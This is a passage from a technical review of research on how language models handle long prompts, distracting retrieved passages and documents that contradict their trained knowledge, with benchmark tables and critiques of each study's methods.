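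Accuracy was usually highest when the passage containing the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 88% when given only that passage and 56% with no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the worst position, it scored lower than with no passages, even though one of them contained the answer.

Dilution doesn't predict this curve. If scores depended only on content, moving the relevant token would leave its share unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations:

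- **Instruction tuning.** The base version of MPT-30B showed the same curve as the tuned one, so instruction tuning did not create it.
- **A late question.** Most language models read the passages before they know the question. Putting the question both before and after the passages hardly changed the pattern.
- **Training length.** Flan-UL2, whose encoder lets each passage draw on later ones, varied by only 1.9 points with position on prompts within its training length. On longer prompts, the dip in the middle appeared.

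Putting the question only at the end did lower accuracy in a simpler test, which asked models to look up a random key in a list. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in the worst position was 46%, and it rose to 100% when the key also appeared before the list. When the key comes first, the model can identify the matching pair as it processes the list. Deciding which passage answers a question is harder, and giving the model the question in advance was not enough.

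These results are from 2023, and the curve does not hold for all language models. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models mostly preferred recent text and often did better with evidence in the middle than at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) attributes the loss in the middle to training that never taught models that any position can hold crucial information. It reports largely overcoming this loss by training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers depended on short segments at varied places in long texts. If so, the effect comes at least partly from training data and not only from architecture.

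### Chroma's tests of 18 models

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised the idea that models become less reliable as their input grows. Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects a small amount of text to put in a prompt, so it benefits commercially if long prompts work badly. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, and released its code.

Most of the tests hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and asked about it. One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the needle was advice to write every week. Accuracy fell as the haystack grew, and fell faster when the needle's wording was less similar to the question. Chroma tested 11 needle positions and, unlike Liu and colleagues, found that position had no notable effect.

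To test distractors, the researchers wrote four sentences that almost answered the question. One gave advice from a college professor instead of a classmate, and another gave advice that the writer no longer believed in. Adding one of these sentences lowered accuracy, adding all four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer prompts. A few sentences barely change the length of a long prompt, so this is good evidence that similar content itself lowers accuracy. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

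Chroma's tests isolate the effect of length less well than its report claims. The researchers wrote the needles to match a common theme in the haystack, such as the writing advice in the essays. A longer haystack therefore held more text on the same subject as the needle, even without the four distractors, and competition from that text could have contributed to the decline as well as length.

All 18 models did better when the sentences of the haystack were shuffled into random order. This was the most surprising result, because a needle should stand out in a coherent essay that it interrupts. Shuffling keeps the length, words and topic the same, so none of these can explain the difference. Chroma suggests that the structure of a text affects how models distribute attention, but did not test this.

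Two other tests used tasks other than finding needles. In the first, models answered 306 questions about a user's chat history, given either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Reasoning raised scores on both versions, but models still did better with the short one. In the second test, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and accuracy fell as the run grew from 25 to 10,000 words. Because the output grows with the input, this test measures sustained copying rather than the effect of a long prompt.

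Research from outside Chroma supports parts of this account. Du and colleagues also found that irrelevant filler lowered performance, and *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* found that competing text had a large effect. Both studies used different tasks and models from Chroma's, so they support its general findings but don't replicate its experiments. Du and colleagues didn't compare shuffled with coherent essays, so their study doesn't test Chroma's most surprising result.

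### Long-context results from 2026

Benchmarks published in 2026 still show lower scores on longer inputs, although in most of them the tasks also get harder as the inputs get longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median model lost 10.4 points at the longer length. Llama 3.1 405B lost 26.5 points and fell behind several much smaller models, while one model's score did not drop. Many models also invented more answers about things the documents never mentioned, with the rate for GLM 4.5 Air rising from 3% to 12%.

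*CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt, found that scores fell with prompt length at every level of reasoning effort. More effort made little difference below 4,000 tokens but helped more of the models at longer lengths. The longer contexts also contain more to learn, as the paper acknowledges, so we would expect scores to fall even if length itself caused no difficulty.

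In the coding tasks of *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents had to make a series of repairs that depended on one another. Longer series also produced longer prompts, but success fell with the length of the series even among runs with similar prompt sizes, and it kept falling after prompts had stopped growing. Without that comparison, the whole decline could have been mistaken for an effect of context length.

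### Related and random documents in retrieval

Retrieval systems are designed to add text that resembles the question, but that text often lacks the answer. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024) compared such text with random documents. The questions came from Google searches, and the documents were 100-word Wikipedia passages. Each prompt included one passage that contained the answer. The table shows accuracy when the prompt had eight other passages, then the answer passage, then the question.

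| Model | Answer passage only | With 8 related passages | With 8 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 56.4% | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| Falcon-7B | 43.3% | 24.2% | 37.0% |
| Phi-2 | 44.4% | 34.2% | 42.6% |
| MPT-7B | 21.5% | 19.4% | 29.1% |

The last two columns have the same number of passages, with the answer passage in the same position, so the differences in scores between them come from content. Related passages did more harm in all four models. Position also mattered. With 18 related passages, Llama scored 38% when the answer passage was next to the question, 23% when it was furthest away and 18% when it was in the middle.

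The paper became known for the claim that random documents can raise accuracy by up to 35% in relative terms. When Llama received four retrieved passages, which might or might not contain the answer, adding 15 random ones raised its accuracy from 19% to 25%. When the answer passage was always included, random passages helped Llama by about 2 points at most, and only when the answer passage was next to the question. Text from Reddit and strings of random words also helped, so the benefit did not come from the documents' content. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that noise may prevent attention from becoming too concentrated, which would be the opposite problem from dilution.

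*The Powerless Noise* instead found that random passages helped because they reduced a fault caused by the original prompt. That prompt asked for at most five tokens and told the model to write "NO-RES" if it found no answer, and the experiment cut the output off after 15 tokens. Llama-3-8B scored 15% with only the answer passage and 69% with 12 random passages added. With only the answer passage, most of its answers were placeholders, each a row of underscores followed by a note to extract at most five tokens. Adding random passages made these placeholders less common.

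When the researchers used each model's chat format, allowed 100 tokens and removed the five-token and "NO-RES" instructions, every model scored above 81% with the answer passage alone. Adding fourteen random passages lowered the five models' accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. With a second wording, Qwen2.5-7B still gained about 2 points from the random passages, but the other four models lost accuracy. Random text was therefore nearly harmless in these tests, as the softmax calculation predicts if models give it low scores. However, the researchers always included the answer passage. They did not repeat the experiment behind the 35% figure, with retrieved passages only, under the better settings.

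### What makes a passage distracting

The harm from related documents has survived better. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage p without the answer misleads a model on a question q. They told the model to answer from the passage or write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer, and defined

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 10%, the distracting effect is 0.9. The researchers called a passage hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if below 0.2. They then put one passage of each kind in a prompt with the answer passage, and averaged the results over both orders to even out the effect of position.

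| Model | Accuracy with the answer passage only | Points lost with a weak distractor | Points lost with a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

The 70-billion-parameter model lost 6 points when given a single hard passage, so size helps only a little. The same passages also tended to distract different models. One weakness of the measure is that it also gives a high score when a model ignores the passage and answers from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this affects all passages for the same question alike, so the measure still ranks those passages correctly. But fixed cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 compare passages across questions, so that argument doesn't apply to them.

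The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage. Those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were the most distracting on average, and those that merely discussed a related topic were the least. One question asked which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*. An added passage described the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, but Falcon-3-3B still gave that film as its answer. This resembles entrainment, in which a word becomes more likely because it has appeared, but the film title was also the kind of answer the question called for.

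Better search does not solve the problem. Passages without the answer were more distracting when they ranked higher in the search results, and re-ranking the results with a second model made the top ones even more distracting. A passage that a strong search system mistakes for an answer is likely to mislead the language model too.

### Training models to ignore irrelevant passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, say that retrieved passages should improve a model's answers when relevant and not worsen them when irrelevant, a standard close to Shaier and colleagues' ideal reader. Adding even the top Google result to the prompt lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy on two of five question sets, and a random passage lowered it sharply on all five.

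This result differs from the finding that random passages are almost harmless because the experiments tested different abilities. Cuconasu and colleagues added random passages to one that contained the answer, so the model could pick out the right one. Yoran and colleagues replaced any useful passage with a random one, so the model had to ignore all the retrieved text and answer from memory.

The first remedy was a small separate model that checked whether the passage supported the answer. If the passage didn't, the system used the answer that the language model gave without retrieval. This prevented harm but also threw away useful passages. The second remedy was fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples for single-step questions and about 1,500 for questions that needed several steps. Each example contained the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability.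 When given random passages, the fine-tuned model did about as well as one trained and tested without retrieval. It also gained more from good passages than the model without fine-tuning did.

Amiraz and colleagues asked whether harder distractors make better training material. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions with five passages each and tested it on other questions from the same set.

| Training passages | Accuracy when a passage has the answer | Accuracy when none does | Overall |
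|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.7% | 12.8% | 40.3% |
| Top search results | 62.4% | 21.0% | 46.9% |
| Re-ranked results | 63.2% | 19.9% | 47.0% |
| Most distracting passages | 59.8% | 32.0% | 49.4% |

Almost all of the advantage of training on hard distractors came from questions where no passage contained the answer and the model had to answer from memory. When a passage did contain the answer, the model did about 3 points worse than after training on re-ranked results. Hard distractors seem to have made the model rely less on its passages, including some that were right. Whether training on them is worthwhile depends on how often a system's search fails and whether its users need answers that the model could not have memorised.

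## Retrieved text that contradicts what the model knows

A retrieved passage can also answer the question directly, but differently from how the model would have answered without it. A good model would weigh each such passage against its own knowledge, since it would repeat the passages' errors if it always followed them and gain nothing from retrieval if it never did. Real models may instead respond to surface features, such as how fluent a passage is or where it appears in the prompt.

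### What weighing would look like

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A model gives its own answer a probability of 70%, then meets a document that names the other answer. Documents of this kind are right 80% of the time. If the model's confidence is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

P(document's answer) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

Had the model started at 95%, the same calculation would give 17%. In general, with confidence c and reliability r,

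log-odds of the document's answer = log(r/(1 − r)) − log(c/(1 − c))

If the model must give one answer, it should therefore follow the document whenever r is greater than c. Each further document adds or subtracts another log(r/(1 − r)), provided the documents make their errors independently, so a copy of an earlier document adds nothing.

| Starting confidence in own answer | One document against | One against, one in favour | Three against |
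|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 98% |
| 70% | 63% | 30% | 96% |
| 95% | 17% | 5% | 77% |

The table gives the probability the model should assign to the rival answer. These probabilities apply only when the user wants the truth, because tasks differ in the way Sun and colleagues describe.

Prompts in these experiments rarely state how reliable the documents are, so how often a model follows them is weak evidence of whether it weighs them against what it learned in training. Other patterns are more informative. A model that weighs the two should follow documents less often when it is more confident in its own answer. Its answer also shouldn't depend on the order of the documents or change when equally good documents are added to both sides.

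### Replacing one name with another

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) created conflicts by replacing every mention of the answer in a passage with another name of the same type. One edited passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

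The researchers fine-tuned T5, an older text-to-text model from Google, on questions paired with one retrieved passage each. They then counted only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage, and measured

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

After training on Natural Questions, a set of Google searches, the model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time, and gave the original up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it gave the original up to 75% of the time. The ratio leaves out the many answers that matched neither name. If 20% of answers were the original, 50% the substitute and 30% something else, the ratio would be 20 / (20 + 50), or 29%.

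On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% to at least 50% as the model grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. This result can hold alongside the seemingly opposite finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily. A larger model can be better both at using the prompt and at memorising facts, and these models had been trained on these answers.

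Some of this behaviour seems sensible. Models trained with poor search results, which often lacked the answer, relied more on memory, while models trained on passages that always contained the answer almost never did. Each had learned how much to rely on a passage from how useful passages were in training. An ideal reader would also doubt a passage that makes no sense, and on questions close to its training data, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time when the edit replaced a number or date with a piece of text.

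Other results suggest that editing a passage disturbs the model even without a conflict. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a name with an alias, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", at least 15% of the answers changed to something that was neither name. When the edit did contradict the original answer, the model also sometimes gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substitute, and nearly half of a sample of these answers did not appear in the passage. For example, given a passage edited to say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

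### Writing the false passage from scratch

An edited passage keeps its old clues. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital and the Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that these leftovers had made models look stubborn. (This Xie is not the author of the Bayesian account.) They tested eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, in four steps:

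1. They asked each model a question without documents and recorded its answer and supporting background.
2. They chose a rival answer and had ChatGPT write a passage in support of it.
3. They used a separate model to check that each passage supported its answer.
4. They dropped questions where the model changed its answer after reading its own background text.

The models mostly kept their answers when given edited passages, and the three commercial models did so especially often. They mostly switched when the passages were written from scratch. When two such passages opposed the model's answer and none supported it, ChatGPT kept its answer on 3.7% of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and works, and GPT-4 did so on 8.9%.

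So the way researchers build a conflict can reverse whether a model appears to favor the retrieved text or its own knowledge. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, but their two kinds of passage differ in other ways too. The new passages had passed a check that they supported the rival answer, and some cited authorities. One cited the French government's official website as evidence that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France. A fairer test of coherence would hold the claims and the number of mentions constant.

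The researchers also conclude that false evidence can easily deceive language models. This is too strong, because their prompts told the models to answer from the evidence. A model that answers "Néma" may just be following that instruction. Giving up many of their answers on PopQA would also have been reasonable, since even GPT-4 answered only 51% of the questions correctly without documents. A model that is 50% confident in its own answer should assign 80% probability to the answer in a single document that is right 80% of the time.

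### Right and wrong documents compared

To tell whether a model weighs a document against its prior answer or always follows the document, researchers need to compare documents that correct the model with documents that mislead it. *ClashEval* (2024) reports results for both, using questions where only the model's prior answer or only the document was right.

| Model | Document wrong: keeps own right answer | Document wrong: adopts its answer | Document right: adopts its answer |
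|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |

Every model adopted right answers from documents more often than wrong ones. The models' own knowledge therefore affected the outcome, because a fixed habit of following documents would give equal rates. This difference is expected if models weigh documents against what they know, since they tend to be more confident when they are right, and a false answer often looks less plausible than a true one. The models differ much more in how often they resist wrong documents than in how often they accept right ones.

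Even the best of these models, Claude Opus, is not always more accurate than a system that always follows the document. When the document is wrong in half of the conflicts, Claude Opus is right 74% of the time and the other system 50%. When the document is wrong in 10% of conflicts, Claude Opus is right 87% of the time and the other system 90%. They are equally accurate when the document is wrong in about 14% of conflicts. A developer with a carefully checked document collection might therefore prefer a system that always follows the document.

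Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, found a different sign that models follow the documents they are given. They used only facts that each model had already shown it knew. In one kind of question, the document supplied half of what the model needed. For example, a document might state that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question might ask for the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The document doesn't contradict what the model knows, so the model only has to add the shape of the Earth.

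On biology questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 36% of the time with no document and 60% of the time with the helpful one. The rate fell to 8% when the prompt contained both halves, so the model could combine the facts but often failed to recall its own half once a document was present. Telling it that the document was insufficient and to use its own knowledge lowered the rate from 60% to 27%. OpenAI's o1-preview chose "unknown" less often with the document (46%) than without it (66%). But Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested, including o1-preview, disregarded its own scientific knowledge in more than 60% of cases.

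These failures seem to reflect a learned assumption that the answer to a question about a document is in the document. They are hard to explain as the models weighing the document against their prior knowledge, because the document gave no reason to doubt that knowledge.

### Documents that disagree with each other

Search results often contain different answers to the same question. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had judged unambiguous. New annotators found more than one possible answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. Those questions averaged 2.5 different answers.

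The 25% figure depends on a broad definition of conflict, which counts any question where different results, each read alone, lead to different answers. One annotator judged each question. When a researcher rechecked 50 of them, agreement about whether a conflict existed was moderate (kappa = 0.615). Still, the conflicting results came from Google searches for ordinary questions, and nobody wrote them to fool a model.

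The annotators most often chose an answer because most of the results supported it. They also considered the source and their own common sense, and less often mentioned the publication date. Majority voting is sensible only if the sources are independent. In the weighing example, three independent documents should move a model from 95% confidence in its own answer to 77% confidence in theirs. If two of the documents are copies of the third, confidence in the rival answer should stay at 17%. There is also often no clear majority, since at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the conflicts.

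Xie and colleagues varied how many passages supported the model's own answer and how many supported a conflicting one. The table shows how often models kept their own answer on PopQA, counting only cases where they chose one of the two.

| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 4% | 9% | 3% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30% | 50% | 22% |
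| 1 for, 1 against | 43% | 65% | 58% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63% | 75% | 63% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86% | 91% | 73% |

The researchers call the models' preference for passages that agree with them confirmation bias, but that label is doubtful. Two equally reliable passages that support opposite answers should cancel out, leaving the model with its original answer. These models had already given that answer without documents and repeated it after reading their own background text, so the 43–65% rate at which they kept it could even be too low. To show bias, the researchers would have to compare these rates with the models' confidence. GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time on questions about the most popular entities, which is consistent with weighing the evidence if the model knows those facts best.

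When the number of passages on each side went from one to two, the rate rose by 5 to 20 points. This is harder to explain by weighing, because the balance stayed even. However, some of the extra passages came from Wikipedia, so the two sides may not have been equally convincing. ChatGPT's rate also hardly changed in the same test on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several reasoning steps.

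Passage order produces the clearest departure from the standard. Llama 2 7B kept its own answer on 33% of PopQA questions when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last. For Google's PaLM 2, the figures were 39% and 72%. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, and order made little difference to GPT-4. For Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2, the position of a passage mattered about as much as having an extra passage on one side.

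### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that determine which answer it gives when its memory and the prompt conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes 2023 work by Yu and colleagues, who observed that some attention heads promote the memorised answer and others promote the answer in the prompt.

A model with separate memory heads and context heads could still be weighing evidence rather than following surface cues. Suppose memory heads raise the logit of "Paris" by 0.85 and context heads raise the logit of "Tokyo" by 1.39. The difference is 0.54, so the softmax gives Tokyo 63%. If the memory heads contribute 2.94 instead, Tokyo gets 17%. These are the same two results as in the weighing example, because Bayes' rule also adds log-odds. The important question is whether memory heads contribute more when the model knows a fact well,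 and context heads more when the document is reliable.

The same arithmetic shows why it is hard to control a model by strengthening or weakening heads. Halving the output of the context heads lowers Tokyo from 63% to 46% in the first case and from 17% to 10% in the second. Because this happens whether or not the document is right, an engineer can use it to make the model rely less on documents, but not to make it better at distinguishing right documents from wrong ones.

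*Memory vs. Context?* reports that later researchers found memory heads and context heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The paper concludes that the 2023 observation doesn't generalise well and that changing a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source. The heads behind contextual entrainment similarly varied with the type of question.

Other methods adjust the balance between retrieved text and the model's own knowledge without singling out attention heads. CK-PLUG, for example, uses changes in the model's confidence to detect conflicts, then alters the probabilities of the tokens involved. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that Qwen2.5-7B, when given false documents, averaged 9% accuracy with CK-PLUG and 11% with ordinary prompting. CK-PLUG lets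 its user choose how much to rely on each source, so another setting might have done better.

*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Wu, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that turns each retrieved document into a small set of added weights, so that the document affects the model in much the same way as its trained knowledge. They report that this makes models more faithful to documents that contradict their knowledge, and that overall performance was best when the prompt also contained the text. However, the method requires training and storing added weights for every passage, or training another network to produce them. It also only increases a document's influence, so a false document would presumably become more persuasive too.

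### Training models to follow documents

The simplest training remedy is to teach a model to rely on the documents it is given. Longpre and colleagues added edited passages to the training set and labelled the substitute name in each as the correct answer. On questions from the training set, the memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy with unedited passages rose from 33% to 40% on questions whose answers were not in the training set, but fell from 71% to 65% on the training questions.

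Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, pursued the same goal by rewarding outcomes. They gave the model an edited passage and rewarded it if its response contained the substitute answer but not the original. They penalized it by the same amount if the original answer appeared, and applied a separate penalty if neither did. A further term discouraged the model from drifting far from its starting point.

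The researchers call a model trustworthy if it answers from the documents alone. In terms of the weighing example, they train it to treat r as 100%. This suits a system that has to report what a set of files contains, but a system that answers factual questions from the open web loses the protection that the model's own knowledge could provide.

### Training models to resist them

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* takes the opposite approach. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, produces several answers from the question alone and several from the question with its documents. It then treats the first group as if the model had given those answers after reading the documents, and compares the two groups:

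advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose three of four memory-based answers are right and only one of four document-based answers is. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The method also multiplies the penalty on wrong memory-based answers by a factor that can go as low as 0.01, so they do little to discourage the model from using its memory. Without this step, the model would tend to stop relying on memory during training, because documents are usually helpful.

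The next table compares this with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, trained on the same mixture of right and wrong documents. Each figure is an average over three question sets.

| Model | Method | Documents right | Documents wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No documents | 28% | 28% |
| | Documents, no training | 69% | 11% |
| | Documents, GRPO | 78% | 24% |
| | Documents, Knowledgeable-R1 | 77% | 37% |
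| Llama-3.1-8B | No documents | 32% | 32% |
| | Documents, no training | 68% | 21% |
| | Documents, GRPO | 80% | 39% |
| | Documents, Knowledgeable-R1 | 78% | 47% |

The method's gains with wrong documents are large, but the paper's claim that it loses nothing with accurate ones is true only in comparison with the untrained models. With accurate documents, it scored about 2 points lower than GRPO on two of Qwen's three question sets and up to 4 points lower on Llama's. Based on the average scores, the method does better than GRPO overall for Qwen if more than about 8% of documents are wrong, and for Llama if more than about 21% are. The paper reports that giving document-based answers more weight in training closes the gap on accurate documents and keeps most of the benefit on wrong ones.

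Resisting false documents accounts for only part of the gain. After training, Qwen scored 37% with false documents, higher than the 28% it scored before training with no documents. In one test, it correctly answered 23% of questions where both the document and its original answer were wrong, compared with 10% after GRPO. Ignoring the document can't explain those correct answers, so training probably also improved the model's recall or taught it to phrase answers in the form that exact-match scoring accepts.

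Questions that Qwen could answer without documents provide better evidence of resistance. When the documents were false, its average accuracy on these questions was 56% after training with GRPO and 78% after training with Knowledgeable-R1. But when the prompt contained both true and false evidence, Knowledgeable-R1 scored only 1 point higher than GRPO on Qwen, and 3 points lower on Llama.

### Detecting the conflict first

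Another approach gives the model explicit information about the conflict. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute three numbers for each question and document, measuring whether the two are about the same thing, whether they agree factually, and whether the model seems able to answer without help. Small trained components turn these numbers into extra vectors at the start of the prompt. The method, called TCR, adds about 0.3% more parameters.

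With Llama-3-8B, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 score of 84, compared with 71 for a prompt-based method. On Natural Questions, with only the top Google result as context, TCR answered 54.8% of questions correctly, compared with 51.2% for the best competing method. The second test is more useful because a real search result can be right, wrong or irrelevant.

The evidence that TCR resists misleading documents is too inconsistent to use. According to the abstract, misleading documents override the model's answers 29.3 points less often with TCR. But in the paper's results, the corresponding measure, marked "lower is better", rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with TCR. The label may be the wrong way round, since the researchers elsewhere describe a fall in this measure as harmful, but the improvement would then be 42.4 points rather than 29.3.

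The researchers also show why missed conflicts matter so much. Suppose 30% of retrieved documents are misleading and the detector misses a fifth of them, while 5% of good documents cause false alarms. The model errs on 10% of ordinary questions, 15% of those where the detector raises an alarm and 80% of those with a missed conflict. Together, misleading documents and false alarms raise the overall error rate by 5.6 points, and missed conflicts account for 4.2 of these.

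TCR does rely more on the document when the model's confidence is lower, as weighing requires. It replaced the model's answer with the document's about 42% of the time when the score for answering without help was below 0.3, and 4% of the time when it was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory whenever the score exceeds 0.7, but that rule doesn't account for the document's reliability. A model that is 75% confident should still defer to a source that is right 95% of the time. TCR was also trained to use the score, so the result doesn't show that a model without that training uses its own confidence.

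### What the accounts of in-context learning predict

If a prompt selects a familiar task, a passage followed by a question should select reading comprehension. In ordinary text, an answer printed after a passage usually agrees with it. A good predictor of text should therefore repeat a coherent passage's answer even if training data elsewhere contradicts it, because it predicts the text that comes next, whether or not that text is true. This explains why models repeat answers from well-written false passages, why a document can suppress knowledge that it doesn't contradict, and why T5 relied on passages more after training on better ones. It explains the order effects in Llama 2 and PaLM 2 less well, unless position carried information in the training text.

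The learning-algorithm view makes a less definite prediction, because a passage is not an input-output pair. If each passage counts as an example, more passages should have more influence, and they do. Gradient descent on all the examples at once would make their order irrelevant, which fits GPT-4 but not Llama 2 7B. Updating after each example would give the last passage the most influence, which fits Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2 but not ChatGPT. No single algorithm of this kind fits all four models.

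Copying heads should raise the probability of a document's answer whether it is true or false, which fits the many cases in which models adopted wrong answers. But copying alone can't explain why models adopted right answers so much more often than wrong ones in *ClashEval*, or why T5 answered "Germany" after the researchers had removed every mention of Germany from the passage. Something has to supply the memorised answer, so the explanation must also include memory heads or an equivalent.

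Scoring explains only a small part of these results. Exact matching put some of T5's correct answers into the "other" category, but Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions and still found large effects. The instructions matter more. In the experiment with one-sentence documents described at the start, models nearly always followed an explicit rule for handling conflicts when given one.

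The newest model tested in these experiments is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, so they don't show how the frontier models of 2026 handle a false document. They also don't vary how reliable the model is told its source is, which would best show whether it weighs the evidence or responds out of habit. A researcher could measure a model's confidence in its answers, tell it that the source is right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, and check whether its answers shift by the amount Bayes' rule requires.
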